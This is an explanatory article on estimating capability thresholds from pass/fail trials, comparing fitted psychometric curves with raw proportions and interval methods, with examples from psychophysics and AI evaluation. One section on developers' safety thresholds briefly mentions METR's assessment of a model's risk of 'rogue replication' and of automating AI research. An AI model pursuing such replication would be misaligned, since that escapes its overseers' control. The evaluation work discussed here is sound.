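# Estimating capability thresholds from pass/fail trials: fitted psychometric curves versus raw proportions

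## What a threshold is and what pass/fail trials record

A capability threshold is the difficulty at which a subject passes a stated share of the time. The subject may be a person in a vision laboratory, a pupil sitting an exam or an AI system working through software tasks. In each case an experimenter sets tasks of graded difficulty, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and estimates the threshold from the results. The usual method is to fit a psychometric curve, an S-shaped function that gives the probability of passing at each difficulty. An experimenter can also just report how often the subject passed. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume beyond that count.

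### One subject, fifty attempts

Take an invented subject, A, who makes ten attempts at each of five levels, from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard).

| Level | Trials | Passes | Raw proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A trial is one attempt at a task, and a level is the task's position on the difficulty scale. The raw proportion, or pass rate, is passes divided by trials, either at one level (60% at level 3) or over the whole record (27 of 50, or 54%).

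In a vision experiment, the difficulty scale is a physical quantity, such as the contrast of a pattern on a screen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it, so the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a threshold in minutes or hours.

A pass/fail record does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure, and the table above also omits the order of the trials. Adding up the ten trials at a level makes sense only if A had roughly the same chance of passing each one. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, consider that assumption justified for well-trained observers but not always for naive ones, who may still be learning during the session. The assumption may also fail for AI systems, because the ten trials at a level may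 be attempts at several different tasks, and tasks with the same nominal difficulty are seldom equally hard.

### A threshold needs a success rate

Subject A's pass rate falls from 60% at level 3 to 20% at level 4, and a straight line between those two points crosses 50% at level 3.25. A straight line between the points for levels 2 and 3 crosses 75% at level 2.5 and 80% at level 2.33. All three levels are thresholds of subject A, estimated from the same fifty trials, so "A's threshold" is ambiguous unless the pass rate is given.

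Psychophysicists, who study how sensation depends on physical stimuli, typically set the threshold between 50% and 90% correct, according to Kuss and colleagues. The choice depends partly on the task. *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) explains that when people compare two stimuli and say which is greater, the 50% point is where the two seem equal. When each trial offers two answers, one of them right, a subject with no ability passes half the time, so a 50% threshold would be useless and 75% is a natural replacement.

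### The four-parameter curve

The straight-line ruler uses only two levels at a time. A psychometric curve uses the whole record. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, write its general form as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here ψ(x) is the probability of passing at level x, and F is an S-shaped function that runs between 0 and 1. Psychophysicists usually put the strength of the stimulus on the horizontal axis, so that their curves rise. On a scale of difficulty the curve falls. One common choice for F is the logistic function, which in its falling form is F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(x − α))). That makes four parameters:

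- α, the threshold parameter, slides the whole curve along the difficulty scale. F equals one half where x = α.
- β, the slope, sets how abruptly the curve drops. A large β means that the subject goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing within a small range of levels.
- γ, the guess rate, is the chance of passing with no ability. It raises the floor of the curve. For a question with four options experimenters normally set it at one quarter; for a task such as writing a working program it is close to zero.
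- λ, the lapse rate, is the chance of failing however easy the task. It lowers the ceiling to 1 − λ. A person may blink at the wrong moment, and an AI system may lose a trial to a broken tool.

The logistic curve fitted to A's record, with guess and lapse rates of zero, has α = 3.20 and β = 2.09. Its predicted pass rates at the five levels are 99%, 92%, 60%, 16% and 2%, against the observed 100%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 0%. The 50% threshold is 3.20 and the 80% threshold is 2.54. Two subjects can have the same threshold at one success rate and clearly different thresholds at another. For example, a subject with the same α as A but half the slope would have the same 50% threshold, but an 80% threshold of 1.87 instead of 2.54.

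Guess and lapse rates are mostly a nuisance because they depend on the test or the subject's attention, not on the ability under study. But they limit which thresholds exist. With a lapse rate of 5%, for example, the pass rate can't reach 99% on any task, however easy. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary only between 0 and 6% when they fit a curve, and they suggest that an observer who truly lapses more often needs more encouragement or possibly should be replaced. Treutwein and Strasburger note that most experimenters estimate only one or two of the four parameters and set the others to reasonable values, since fitting all four becomes unstable when there are few trials.

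The term "threshold parameter" can mislead, because α is the 50% threshold only when there is no guessing or lapsing. Wichmann and Hill use "threshold" for the point where F, not ψ, equals one half, which in a two-choice task means about 75% correct. Other conventions exist, and they can give quite different thresholds for the same data. In an example from *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, part of the documentation for the widely used Palamedes Toolbox, an observer sees patterns at five contrasts, 100 trials each, and gets 58, 62, 78, 85 and 95 right. Two formulas produce identical fitted curves, but one returns a threshold of 0.0594 and the other 0.0402. The first formula places its threshold 63% of the way up the curve's rise and the second places it halfway, which in this example comes to about 81% and about 75% correct. Defining the threshold as the level at which the probability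 of passing, ψ, equals a stated value removes the ambiguity.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior, interval

Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the parameters that make the observed record most probable, which for A's fifty passes and fails gives α = 3.20. The likelihood of a curve is the probability of that record if the curve were the true one. At level 3, for example, six passes in ten trials would have probability 0.25 if A's true chance of passing were 60%, 0.21 if it were 50%, and only 0.04 if it were 30%. The likelihood of a whole curve is the product of fifty factors, ψ(x) for each pass and 1 − ψ(x) for each fail. With the slope held fixed, moving A's threshold from 3.2 to 3.5 makes the record about two and a half times less probable, and moving it to 4.0 makes the record roughly 700 times less probable.

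A prior is a probability distribution over a parameter before anyone has seen the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data. If the prior comes from many earlier subjects whose 50% thresholds were scattered around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the centre of A's posterior is about 3.1 instead of 3.2. This shift towards the centre of the prior is called shrinkage. It is slight here because A has fifty trials, most of them near the steep part of the curve, and would be much stronger with five. People who never mention priors often use one anyway. Treutwein and Strasburger point out that fixing a parameter at a single value, such as a lapse rate of zero, is the same as giving it a prior with no width.

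An interval is a range of thresholds that remain plausible given the record. A standard approximation puts A's 95% interval for the 50% threshold at roughly 2.8 to 3.6, so fifty trials locate the threshold to within about one level. Kuss and colleagues distinguish two readings of such an interval. In the Bayesian reading, the threshold lies inside it with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. In the frequentist reading, the 95% describes the procedure, meaning that 95% of the intervals would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated endlessly, and no probability is assigned to this particular interval. Frequentist intervals are commonly computed with the bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates many artificial records from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each one and looks at how much the resulting thresholds vary.

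### The other kind of capability threshold

AI developers use the word differently in their safety policies, where a capability threshold is a level of danger at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, describes "High" capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as capability that could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a system that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a system that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the system.

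The definitions are verbal. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a system counts as Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Neither clause specifies how often the system must succeed, or in how many attempts. OpenAI placed its system Astra at this level in September 2026 after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, according to its *Path to Astra*. That judgement drew on several kinds of evidence and could not have come from a single curve.

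An estimated threshold can inform such a judgement if someone decides which tasks represent the dangerous act and what success rate matters. Suppose a developer takes level 4 tasks to represent the act. A's 50% threshold is 3.2, and even the top of its interval, 3.6, is below level 4. However, A passed two of ten trials at level 4, and at that rate an attacker who can make ten independent attempts, with no penalty for failing, would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A's 10% threshold on the fitted curve is about 4.25, which is above level 4. If a single failure would expose the attack, an 80% or 90% threshold is more relevant, and A's are well below level 4. Someone has to choose the success rate by considering the harm, because the trials can't determine it.

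When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the system's 50% threshold at 162 minutes of skilled human work, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR cited this estimate, along with the absence of risk-critical changes in the system's design or training, in judging the system a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to the automation of AI research and "rogue replication". The top of the range is more than four times the bottom. The upper end matters most for a safety decision, so that judgment should also hold at 350 minutes.

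Sometimes the main problem is the tasks. Anthropic (2026), introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, admits that its pre-set capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its systems now pass most of its quick, easy biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not think the passes show that the risk is high. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. More trials on the same tests would narrow the statistical interval but would not settle how high the risk is. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified its definition of the threshold for AI research and development, after readers had found the language unclear. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a system predicts text, as a basis for thresholds shared between companies, to be used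 alongside other evaluations.

### Old methods and present positions

The statistical problem is much older than AI. According to Treutwein and Strasburger, Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 transforming the response proportions so that the S-shaped curve became a straight line, then fitting that line. Müller (1879) and Urban (1908) gave more weight to the more reliable points, and Finney's probit analysis refined the weights step by step until, in large samples, the result agreed with maximum likelihood. Toxicologists use the same mathematics, with the dose of a poison in place of the level and death in place of a pass. Educational testers use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every question together with the ability of every pupil, whereas Fechner could take his physical scale as given. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a Bayesian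 version of item response theory to METR's results for AI systems.

There are three ways to treat a record like A's. The first is to report only the raw proportions. The second is to fit a psychometric curve to each subject separately and read the threshold off the curve. The third is to estimate all subjects and tasks together in a hierarchical model, which treats them as draws from a common distribution, so that each estimate also uses information from the others (partial pooling). For A, the first two hardly differ at a 50% success rate, where the straight line between raw proportions gave 3.25 and the curve gave 3.20. At 80% they are further apart, at 2.33 and 2.54, even though A's record is unusually tidy.

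## The case for reporting raw proportions

A raw proportion requires few assumptions. Subject A passed six of ten trials at level 3, so the estimate of A's pass rate there is 60%, and anyone with the record can check it. Analysts don't have to choose a curve, fix a lapse rate or trust fitting software, so two of them using the same record will get the same figure unless one miscounts.

The uncertainty is almost as easy to check. If the trials are independent and A has the same probability p of passing each one, the number of passes k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

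P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k passes can occur among n trials. Ordinary curve fitting makes the same two assumptions about the trials at each level, and adds one about how the levels are related.

### Intervals for a single proportion

The interval in most textbooks uses the normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed proportion p̂:

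p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For level 3 this gives roughly 30% to 90%. The approximation works well with many trials and a pass rate near 50%. With few trials or an extreme pass rate, the binomial distribution is lopsided but the interval is still symmetric, so A's nine passes in ten at level 2 produce an interval from 71% to 109%. The standard error is also unreliable, because it depends on an observed proportion that may be far from the true one. After A's ten passes in ten at level 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten passes can't prove that A never fails.

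Suppose a subject's true pass rate is 90% and an experimenter runs ten trials. The subject has a 35% chance of passing all ten, in which case the nominal 95% interval has zero width and excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes most of this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed proportion. The interval contains every p whose distance from the observed proportion is at most 1.96 of these standard errors. At level 3 the lower end is 31.3%, because a true rate of 31.3% has a standard error of 14.7 points, and adding 1.96 times that to 31.3% gives the observed 60%. The centre of the interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is roughly the proportion of passes after adding two passes and two fails to the record.

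The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. At level 3, with six passes in ten, it runs from 26.2% to 87.8%. If the true rate were 26.2%, six or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and if it were 87.8%, six or fewer would have the same probability. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. Because passes come in whole numbers, coverage usually exceeds 95% and the intervals are wider than necessary.

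The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After k passes in n trials, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For level 3 that is 7/12, or 58.3%. The prior has the same effect as adding one pass and one fail to the data, which is noticeable with ten trials and negligible with a thousand. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end.

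| A's record | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 58.7% to 97.7% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
| 2 of 10 | −4.8% to 44.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% | 2.5% to 55.6% | 6.0% to 51.8% |

For the subject with a true rate of 90% and ten trials, the Wilson and Beta intervals each contain that rate 93% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval does so 99% of the time.

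Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods for small tests of AI systems. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to theirs at every size.

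The simulation slightly favours the Beta interval, because it drew pass rates from the uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal ones. The normal interval's defects also appeared in real results. On a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest, some systems' normal intervals extended outside the range 0 to 1 and others had zero width.

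All of the simple intervals are reliable only if the trials are independent. If several questions concern the same passage, a subject who misreads it may fail them all. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated such clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage. Likewise, five attempts at each of two level 3 tasks would give less information about level 3 tasks in general than one attempt at each of ten.

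### How quickly does plain accuracy settle?

AI developers often report Pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, compared it with plain accuracy and with the Beta posterior. They showed that accuracy and the posterior mean always rank systems identically if the prior is uniform and every system has the same number of trials on each question. This is because the posterior mean for a question is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is now the number of passes in n trials, and it rises in a straight line with k when n is fixed. The posterior also gives an uncertainty for each score.

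They first tested the scores on eleven artificial systems, each a set of 30 biased coins standing in for 30 questions, with known average success rates from 23% to 73%. Over 1,000 simulated experiments, accuracy recovered the true order with fewer trials than Pass@2, Pass@4 or Pass@8. But two systems with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1% came out in the right order only 83.7% of the time after 80 trials per question, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each system.

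Hariri and colleagues then ran 20 real systems on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per question. In a comparison of eleven of the systems, the accuracy ranking reached its final order after an average of 44 trials on one set and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k. Circularity weakens this evidence, because the "correct" ranking was itself the accuracy ranking after all 80 trials. The coin simulation avoids that problem, but its target was also average accuracy, which Pass@k isn't meant to estimate. Neither experiment compared accuracy with a fitted curve.

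Their method can also give an interval for an overall pass rate. A passed 27 of 50 trials, or 54%, with a Wilson interval of 40% to 67%. That interval assumes all fifty trials had the same chance of success, although A passed every trial at level 1 and none at level 5. If the experimenter fixed ten trials per level in advance, it is better to compute a posterior for each level's pass rate and average the five rates. This gives 53.3% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, or an interval of about 44% to 63%. The wider Wilson interval would suit a test that drew its tasks at random from a larger pool.

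Hariri and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform prior with results from an older version of the same artificial system. This improved the ranking when the new version had only a few trials. But a prior worth 16 old trials per question made the ranking worse once the new version had more trials.

### A threshold without a chosen curve

Raw proportions can also give a threshold, most simply by linear interpolation. A's pass rate falls from 60% at level 3 to 20% at level 4, so a straight line between those two points crosses 50% at 3 + 10/40 = 3.25.

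Only the twenty trials at levels 3 and 4 affect this estimate, and each has a large effect on it. If A had passed five trials at level 3 instead of six, the estimate would be 3.0.

The Spearman-Kärber method uses the pass rate at every level. It treats A as having a limit that varies from trial to trial, with A passing any task below the limit and failing any task above it. The pass rate at a level is then the share of limits above that level, and the drop between two levels is the share of limits between them. Between levels 3 and 4, for example, the pass rate drops from 60% to 20%, so 40% of A's limits are in that gap. The method places them all at the midpoint, 3.5, does the same for every other gap, and averages all the limits.

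| Gap between levels | Share of limits | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.20 |

With equally spaced levels and ten trials at each, the threshold from the raw proportions is 0.5 plus the total number of passes divided by ten. The 27 passes here give 3.20, which matches the threshold from the fitted logistic curve to two decimals. Changing one result at any level from pass to fail lowers the estimate by 0.1.

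The standard error is also simple to calculate. Here the threshold is 0.5 plus the sum of the five proportions, so its variance is the sum of the five binomial variances, p̂(1 − p̂)/n. For A this is (0 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0)/10 = 0.049, which gives a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 3.6, the same range as the fitted curve gave. The interval is probably slightly too narrow because levels 1 and 5 contribute no uncertainty, for the same reason that the normal interval collapsed at level 1.

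Miller and Ulrich (2001), in *On the analysis of psychometric functions*, argued for applying this method to psychophysical data. The method generally gave less biased and less variable estimates of a curve's location and spread than probit analysis, the standard curve-fitting technique. Ulrich and Miller, in *Threshold estimation in two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) tasks*, later extended it to trials with two possible answers, where guessing keeps the pass rate from falling to zero. They point out that the threshold and its standard error can both be found with a pocket calculator.

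The method requires the shares to add up to one, so the proportions have to run from 100% down to 0%, or the analyst has to state where they would reach those values. Without the trials at level 5, for example, the analyst would have to decide where to put the last 20% of A's limits. *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, a study of how people judge which of two events came first, set end points at 225 milliseconds either side of zero in one experiment and 400 in another, and its conclusions generally held for other end points too. The proportions must also never rise with difficulty, so the analyst may first have to smooth out chance reversals with isotonic regression.

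Spearman-Kärber estimates the average limit, whereas the 50% threshold is the median limit. The two are equal if the underlying curve is symmetric but can differ otherwise. The average also doesn't give an 80% threshold, which requires interpolation or some assumption about the curve's shape.

### Accuracy on retest

A good measure of a stable ability should give similar results when the same person takes the test again. Inglis and Gilmore (2014) used this standard in *Indexing the approximate number system* to compare raw accuracy with a fitted parameter. The approximate number system is the hypothesised mental ability to judge quantities without counting. Researchers usually test it by showing people two groups of dots and asking which has more.

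The fitted parameter was the Weber fraction, w, from a psychometric curve that assumes a person's impression of n dots varies around n with a standard deviation of w times n. A person with a smaller w can therefore distinguish numbers that are closer together. With w = 0.25, the average for the adults in the study, the impression of 20 dots has a standard deviation of five.

Inglis and Gilmore tested 49 adults and 56 children aged seven to nine. Each person did the same 80 trials four times, twice in a row in each of two sessions a week apart. Each trial showed two groups of dots for at most one second, and the ratio of the smaller group to the larger was about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The analysis left out 21 children who had not scored significantly above chance all four times. Reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, so 1 would mean perfect consistency.

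| Retest | Group | Accuracy | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 80 trials | Adults | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Immediate, 80 trials | Children | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| One week, 80 trials | Adults | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| One week, 80 trials | Children | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| One week, 160 trials | Adults | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| One week, 160 trials | Children | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Accuracy was more reliable in every row, though often only slightly. The gap was clearest for adults with 160 trials. A third measure, the slope of each person's accuracy against the ratio of the two groups, was much less reliable, with one-week reliabilities of 0.27 for adults and −0.13 for children after 80 trials.

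Inglis and Gilmore suggest that skew explains the weakness of the Weber fraction, w. Accuracy was roughly symmetric across people, but the fitted values of w had a long upper tail, with a skewness of 0.75 for adults and 1.19 for children (zero is symmetric). The curve produces this tail because w goes to infinity as accuracy falls towards 50%. In the formula that best described their data, w = 0.13 · a^(−4.1), where a is accuracy, a fall from 95% to 94% raises w by 0.007, while a fall from 55% to 54% raises it by 0.12, about 17 times as much. One unlucky trial can therefore greatly increase a weak performer's w. Accuracy was below 50% in 10 of the 420 blocks, and no Weber fraction exists for those.

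If skew is the cause, much of the disadvantage may come from the scale rather than the fitting. Taking the logarithm of w would shrink that ratio from 17 to less than 2. Inglis and Gilmore say that Weber fractions need a suitable transformation before this kind of correlation, but they didn't report reliabilities for transformed values. Their results are good evidence against correlating untransformed Weber fractions, but weaker evidence that fitting a curve loses information.

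### When the mix of tasks changes

The retest also favored accuracy because everyone saw the same 80 trials each time. It therefore did not test the main objection to an overall pass rate, which is that the rate depends on which tasks the experimenter chose.

Suppose A takes two more tests of fifty trials and performs exactly as before at every level. The tests differ only at the two ends of the scale.

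| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate | 100% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0% | |
| Trials, easy test | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Trials, hard test | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 19 of 50 (38%) |

A's overall pass rate is 30 points lower on the hard test even though A hasn't changed. The Wilson intervals, 54% to 79% and 26% to 52%, don't overlap. Both intervals are valid, but each describes the uncertainty about A's pass rate on one particular mix of tasks. Anyone who took the two rates as measures of ability would conclude that A had got worse, and the intervals would seem to support that conclusion.

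This objection doesn't apply to proportions reported level by level. Both tests have the same five proportions, so interpolation still gives 3.25 and Spearman-Kärber still gives 3.20. But many tests have no neat levels. If each task has its own difficulty, such as the number of minutes it takes a skilled person, hardly any two tasks share a level. The analyst then has to group them into bands, and the choice of bands affects the estimate. Merging A's levels 1 and 2 into a band at 1.5, and levels 3 and 4 into a band at 3.5, moves the interpolated 80% threshold from 2.33 to 2.05.

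Inglis and Gilmore measured the effect of the mix of easy and hard trials by dividing their trials into an easier and a harder set. People's accuracy differed between the sets by an average of 1.24 standard deviations, and their fitted Weber fractions by 0.28. So the Weber fraction was much less sensitive to the mix than accuracy was, but the mix still affected it.

DeWind and Brannon (2016), in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, give a starker example. The same person will do very well comparing groups in a ratio of 3 to 1 and no better than chance at 11 to 10. DeWind and Brannon reanalysed data from 57 people who had each taken two common versions of the dot test, which used different ratios and different rules for the size and spacing of the dots. In the original analysis, by Clayton, Gilmore and Inglis, accuracy on the two versions did not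 correlate significantly. DeWind and Brannon fitted a curve that also accounted for dot size and spacing, and the resulting Weber fractions did correlate (r = 0.335, p = 0.013).

The contrast is less sharp than "significant" against "not significant" suggests. The correlation in accuracy pointed in the same direction, and a correlation of 0.335 is modest. DeWind and Brannon also excluded three people where the original analysis had excluded ten. Part of the improvement may come from the corrections for size and spacing, which a curve based on number alone would not include. The retest reliability of their Weber fractions was 0.47 for one version and 0.35 for the other, with 60 and 96 trials per block, which was no better than Inglis and Gilmore's. People also had systematically lower Weber fractions on one version than on the other, so even after the corrections a person's score depended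 partly on which test they took.

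## The case for fitting a curve to each subject

Fitted curves make it possible to compare subjects who took different tests. Suppose one experimenter gives A only levels 1 to 3 and another gives A only levels 3 to 5, with ten trials at each level and the same results as before. A passes 25 of 30 trials (83%) on the first test and 8 of 30 (27%) on the second. Logistic curves fitted separately to the two records put A's 50% threshold at 3.17 and 3.23, close to the 3.20 from the full record.

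Raw proportions can't provide an estimate of A's 50% threshold from the easier test alone. A's pass rate there never falls below 60%, so there is no 50% point to interpolate, and the Spearman-Kärber method requires someone to decide where the top 60% of A's limits lie. A fitted curve can extrapolate beyond the data because it assumes a logistic shape. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the full record, and even the 0.35 figure assumes that the logistic shape is correct.

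The curve also uses the thirty trials that interpolation ignores when estimating the 50% threshold. The curve's estimate has a standard error of 0.22, compared with about 0.30 for interpolation, which would need almost twice as many trials to match it. Spearman-Kärber matches the curve's standard error on the full record. For the 80% threshold on A's record, the curve has no such advantage over interpolation, with a standard error of 0.28 compared with 0.27.

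Finally, the curve predicts A's pass rate at levels A never attempted: 81% at level 2.5, 35% at level 3.5 and 0.3% at level 6. New trials could easily test the first two predictions, but testing the third would take hundreds of trials.

### Finding the best curve for subject A

With guess and lapse rates of zero, the logistic curve has two unknowns, the threshold α and the slope β. Software usually works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product of fifty small factors into a sum:

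log L(α, β) = Σ [k · log ψ(x) + (n − k) · log(1 − ψ(x))]

The sum runs over the five levels, with k passes in n trials at each. No formula gives the maximum directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it. Newton's method chooses each step from the gradient and curvature of log L. Starting from a threshold of 3 and a slope of 1, it proceeds like this:

| Step | Threshold α | Slope β | Passes predicted | A's record is less probable than under the best curve by a factor of |
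|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 28 |
| 1 | 3.15 | 1.58 | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 1.95 | 26.9 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 2.08 | 27.0 | 1.00 |

One more step gives a slope of 2.09, and after that the values stop changing. The best curve is the only logistic curve that matches both A's total of 27 passes and the average level of A's passed trials, which is 2.0.

If the slope is held fixed, the trials at level 3 supply about half of the information about A's threshold, those at level 4 supply 28% and those at level 2 supply 15%. Levels 1 and 5 together supply only 7%, because their results were almost certain in advance.

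Solving the curve for a success rate p gives the corresponding threshold:

x = α − ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the slope drops out and the threshold is α. At 80% the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.386, and the threshold is 3.20 − 1.386/2.09 = 2.54. Any error in the slope therefore affects the 80% threshold, and fifty trials give only a rough estimate of A's slope. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.2 for the slope. The interval for the 80% threshold is 2.0 to 3.1, somewhat wider than the 2.8 to 3.6 for the 50% threshold.

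### An interval from simulated records

The approximation behind those intervals is only reliable with plenty of trials. The parametric bootstrap avoids it by assuming the fitted curve is true, simulating records from it, and fitting a new curve to each record. For A, one simulated record might have 10, 10, 7, 3 and 0 passes, which gives a 50% threshold of 3.50 and an 80% threshold of 2.94. Another might have 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 passes, which gives 3.00 and 2.22. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values for each threshold form its interval.

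The simulated records come from the fitted curve, which is only an estimate of the true curve. If the fitted curve is too steep, for example, the records will vary too little and the interval will be too narrow. Kuss and colleagues say the intervals' accuracy depends crucially on that of the original fit, which is least certain when there are few trials.

### Priors on the curve

With few trials, a maximum-likelihood fit of all four parameters may produce impossible estimates, such as a negative lapse rate. Treutwein and Strasburger dealt with this by giving each parameter a prior and choosing the curve with the highest posterior probability. Their prior for the threshold was almost flat over the tested range, while their prior for the lapse rate favoured small values.

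The method was tested on simulated observers with 891 combinations of parameters. Each observer did 200 sessions of 100 trials, with every trial at a different level. The average error in the threshold was within 2% of the tested range for most combinations and never exceeded 8%, but the method underestimated high lapse rates. Threshold estimates from single sessions were less reliable. For some combinations their standard deviation was 14% of the range or more, partly because most trials were far from the threshold.

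Trials near the threshold helped a lot. In another simulation, the computer chose each level based on the previous answers, and an average of 18 trials was enough to estimate all four parameters in a yes/no task. The threshold estimates had no systematic error, but the slope estimates tended to be too steep. That simulation covered only one observer of each type, so it doesn't show that 18 trials are generally enough.

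Treutwein and Strasburger's procedure finds a single best curve. Kuss and colleagues instead drew samples from the posterior, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the simplest version of this method, a program starts at one combination of threshold, slope and lapse rate and proposes another nearby. If the posterior is higher there, the program moves. If the posterior is a third as high, it moves with probability one third. In the long run, the program visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the middle 90% of the sampled thresholds form a 90% interval. For an observer who did 650 trials of a contrast task, that interval ran from 1.8% to 2.6% contrast.

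Kuss and colleagues then compared their intervals with bootstrap intervals on 1,000 simulated records for each condition. The table shows how often each method's 90% interval contained the true threshold.

| Trials | True lapse rate | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5% | 78.3% | 91.1% |
| 90 | 15% | 70.7% | 92.2% |
| 360 | 5% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| 360 | 15% | 79.5% | 92.6% |
| 900 | 5% | 84.8% | 91.9% |
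| 900 | 15% | 81.8% | 90.1% |

The Bayesian intervals contained the true threshold more often than the bootstrap intervals, and width alone doesn't explain this, because they were wider with 90 trials but narrower with 900. However, Kuss and colleagues gave both methods some information about lapse rates. They used a different prior for the observers who lapsed more, and set corresponding limits for the bootstrap, on the grounds that an experimenter would have a rough idea of how attentive a subject is. They note that both methods are highly sensitive to this information, so an experimenter who misjudges the lapse rate is likely to get worse results.

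### When performance drifts between blocks

All of these fits assume that the chance of passing at each level stays constant, but tiredness or lost concentration can change it. If A does ten trials at level 3 on a good day and ten on a bad day, the two pass rates will tend to differ by more than the binomial distribution predicts. This extra variation, called overdispersion, makes ordinary intervals too narrow, whether or not they are Bayesian.

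Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, added a fifth parameter to handle it. Their program, psignifit 4, uses a beta-binomial model, in which each block of trials has its own pass probability. These probabilities follow a beta distribution centred on the curve, and the new parameter η, between 0 and 1, controls how widely they scatter. For a block of N trials, the variance of the pass rate is

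[1 + (N − 1)η²] · ψ(1 − ψ)/N

The second part is the ordinary binomial variance, and the bracket is the factor that inflates it. If the curve gives 60% at a block's level and η is 0.2, the standard deviation of the pass rate rises from 15.5 to 18.1 points with ten trials, and from 4.9 to 10.9 points with a hundred. Extra trials in the same block average out the luck of individual trials, but not a change in the subject's performance that affects the whole block. Even with unlimited trials in the block, the standard deviation would be 9.8 points, and only more blocks would reduce the uncertainty further.

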